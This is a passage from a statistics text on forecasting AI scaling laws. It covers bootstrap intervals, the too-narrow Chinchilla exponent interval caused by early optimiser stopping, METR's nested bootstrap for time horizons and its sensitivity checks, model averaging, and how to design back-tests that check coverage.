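Resampling replaces the covariance formula with simulation. The simplest version draws nine models at random from the original nine, with repeats allowed, refits the curve and records the forecast. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of forecasts, which is the range. The method works for any curve and doesn't require equal variances, but it is less reliable with a small sample. With nine models, 35% of the draws leave out the largest one, and resampling a few families has the same problem. Drawing models one at a time also treats related models as independent.

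The other version keeps every compute value in place, shuffles the residuals among the models, adds them to the fitted curve and refits, so every draw includes the largest model's compute. This method assumes that all scores are equally noisy, while the wild bootstrap does not. Both methods give ranges that are too narrow unless the forecaster enlarges the residuals first.

Either version gives a confidence band. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the spread of refits shrinks as a study adds runs, and that it leaves out both the noise in a new observation and any bias from a badly chosen functional form. Adding a randomly drawn residual to each refitted forecast accounts for the noise but not the bias, because every refit uses the same form.

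### The Chinchilla intervals

Resampling also depends on the optimiser finding the best fit in every draw. DeepMind's Chinchilla study is the best-known case where the optimiser failed to do this. It estimated an exponent, a = β/(α + β), for how fast the best model size grows with compute. At a = 0.5, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. DeepMind reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

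*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a published figure and refitted the loss formula, leaving out five runs with very little data for their size. The fit gave a = 0.51, with a standard error of 0.018 from 4,000 resamples. An 80% interval would be about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

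One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors later confirmed the cause. An optimiser stops when further steps barely reduce the quantity it is minimising. DeepMind had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made that quantity hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped too early. Because this happened in every resample, the constants hardly moved from their starting values, and DeepMind's interval measured how little they had moved.

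The early stop also affected the estimate itself. DeepMind's constants imply that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the study's two other methods and with how DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model. The published constants were also rounded, and printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the formula's data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

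Besiroglu and colleagues had read the losses from the colours of points in a figure, to an accuracy of about 0.01, which was a possible objection to their result. Sun and Xiao (2026) largely removed this objection in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* by decoding the stored coordinates of 115 runs from another of the study's figures. They got an interval 0.045 wide around a = 0.50. The narrow interval reappeared when they started every refit from the solution for the full data.

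A good starting point is harmless if the optimiser then runs until it reaches the new minimum, but it may stop early. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, Li and colleagues started one fit from DeepMind's published constants and ended up with almost the same law, even though a search from thousands of starting points found a closer fit. Refitting a few resamples from several distant starting points takes little compute and can reveal this problem. Searching over the exponents alone, as variable projection does, makes an early stop less likely.

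### Resampling tasks and attempts

So far the resampling has treated each model's score as given. Where a score rests on a limited set of tasks, a nested bootstrap can estimate how much the choice of tasks matters. METR uses one for its time horizons. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. One draw goes like this:

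1. Draw task families at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks.
3. Within each chosen task, draw attempts.
4. Refit the model's success curve and record the time horizon.

The intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. Resampling only attempts, and not tasks, would make them much too narrow, because eight attempts at one task give little information about other tasks.

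METR draws tasks separately for each model, which is fine for a range around one model's horizon. For a range around a trend, every model should get the same drawn tasks, because an easy draw raises all their horizons together.

Nested resampling doesn't capture the uncertainty from any choice that stays the same in every draw. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR tested several of these choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours.

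| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves for success against task length | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Cap on task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |

The note compares the standard logistic curve with eleven alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, splines and a plain rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

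The logistic curve is sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure there flattens the whole curve. The curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to limit this shift. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record.

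A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve does. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had scored high on a few of those tasks, which involved research engineering. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside its intervals and that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty. That seems right for any one change, but nearly all the changes lower the newest models' 50% horizons, so their effects add up instead of mostly cancelling as random errors would. Using only private tasks and correcting for noisy task lengths gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. The changes also affect the newest model most, and that model has the most influence on an extrapolated trend.

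### Averaging over several forms

METR's comparison lists the alternatives side by side. A forecaster who needs one range can instead average over forms. Give form j a weight p_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and let v_j be the variance of its forecast Q̂_j. The combined forecast and its variance are

$$\bar Q = \sum_j p_j \hat Q_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \sum_j p_j\Big[v_j + (\hat Q_j - \bar Q)^2\Big]$$

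The second term in the brackets adds the disagreement between the forms. A common weight is proportional to e^(−AIC/2), which gives the line 63% and the quadratic 37% for the nine made-up scores. Their forecasts at x = 26 are 76% and 80%, so the weighted average is about 78%. Its standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the line alone.

Forecasts from the three transformed fits to the same scores (a line in the score, in its logit, and in the log of its negative log) spread further apart with extrapolation distance. Their standard deviation is 1.4 points at x = 26, 3.3 at x = 27 and 6.2 at x = 28.

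AIC weights are a weakness here because AIC doesn't measure extrapolation error. Equal weights, or weights based on errors in past extrapolations, are easier to defend. The average also includes only the candidate curves, so if they all rise smoothly, the range won't allow for a sudden jump in scores.

### Designing a back-test

All of these ranges rest on assumptions, and a back-test is the most direct way to check whether those assumptions held in the past. Li and colleagues found that most of the 51 scaling-law papers they surveyed did not meaningfully validate their laws.

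The held-out models should be the largest or the latest, not a random sample, because a law that closely fits the existing scores can still extrapolate badly. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained image models on subsets of seven datasets, fitted four laws to runs of up to 50 million image views, and predicted accuracy for runs of up to 400 million. On ImageNet, their new law had the smallest average error on the fitted runs (0.8 points) and the largest on the held-out ones (9.5 points). A law that uses only the number of views had errors of 2.3 and 5.1 points. One variant of the new law, tested on driving images, missed the fitted scores by 0.09 points on average and the held-out scores by 241 points.

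Forecasters should settle the functional form, the transform and the rules for dropping runs before they look at the held-out scores. If they try ten forms and report only the lowest error, that error is low partly by luck. Nezhurina and colleagues used held-out runs to choose between a power law with an error floor and one without. The form with the floor had the lower error at both cutoffs they tried, which is reasonable evidence for that form. But because they used this error to choose the form, it is no longer a clean estimate of how well the form forecasts. The later comparisons with models trained on 12.8 billion pairs are a better test.

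Results also depend on where the fitted data end, as Apple's tests with several cutoffs showed. Bryant and Liu turn a moving cutoff into a range:

1. Sort the training runs by compute, fit the smallest 40%, and predict all the others.
2. Record each error as the log of the predicted loss over the actual loss.
3. Move the cutoff up by 5% of the runs and repeat, stopping after 85%.
4. Take the range that leaves out 5% of the errors at each end, and put it around the new forecast.

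For benchmark scores, the errors could be measured in points or logits instead. This range includes the noise of individual runs and the misfit of the form, to the extent that both appeared in the past. It can be asymmetric, which is useful if a form tends to forecast too high.

The range assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones. The procedure pools errors from short and long extrapolations, so the range has the same relative width one step beyond the data as it does far beyond. A safer version keeps only errors from extrapolations about as long as the planned one. The procedure also reuses runs, so a study with 240 runs would yield about 900 errors from only 144 different runs.

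Average errors mean little without a simple baseline. In the earlier test that held out the two largest of the nine made-up models, the line missed them by 3.4 and 1.5 points. A forecast of no further progress would have missed them by 1 and 10. The line is clearly better on average here, but on a benchmark where scores have almost levelled off, a no-progress forecast would also have a small error, and a curve that missed by 1 point might have added nothing. In the image study, the law that uses only the number of views did at least as well as the new law on four of the seven datasets. When Barseghyan and colleagues scored the same models with a different classifier, the new law was the best of the four laws on only one dataset.

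A back-test should also report coverage, the share of held-out scores that fall inside their intervals, because a method can have a small average error and still produce intervals that are far too narrow. It should report the intervals' width too, since intervals from 0% to 100% would contain every score without being informative.

### When only a few models are held out

Back-test results are also uncertain. Barseghyan and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by resampling the held-out runs 10,000 times and recalculating the average error each time, without refitting the laws. On satellite images from Maxar, the average error was 0.93 points (95% interval 0.56 to 1.37) for the new law and 1.16 points (0.92 to 1.42) for the law based on views alone. They note that these intervals omit uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws. Every run used a single seed. Each dataset had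 only 10 to 24 held-out runs, and these were not independent because runs with different budgets shared the same early training before branching off.

Coverage is hard to measure with only a few held-out models. Suppose a method's 90% intervals contain only 70% of new scores. With ten independent held-out models, at least nine scores would fall inside their intervals 15% of the time. With five models, all five scores would do so 17% of the time.

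The evidence is weaker if the held-out models are related. If five models come from one family and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that all five fall inside the faulty intervals rises to 29%. One unusual training set can also put a whole family outside sound intervals. By the formula for shared errors, those five models count as about 1.5 independent ones. Holding out one model from each of five developers would be a much better test than holding out five sizes from one.

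A significance test over resamples can give a very small p-value even when few runs are held out. Bryant and Liu compared their form with five rivals on nine sets of training runs. They refitted each pair of forms to 200 resamples of the training data, counted how often theirs had the lower held-out error, and applied a sign test to the count. On the set from Gadre and colleagues' study, which has 35 runs with 4 held out, their form beat the closest rival in 69% of resamples, which they report as significant at p < 0.001. But all 200 comparisons use the same four held-out runs, and using 2,000 resamples would make the p-value even smaller without adding any runs. Bryant and Liu say that a narrow margin on this set isn't meaningful. They also report results for two ways of choosing the held-out runs, by compute and by amount of data. On this set the errors are identical for both, so their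 18 tests apparently include the same four runs twice.
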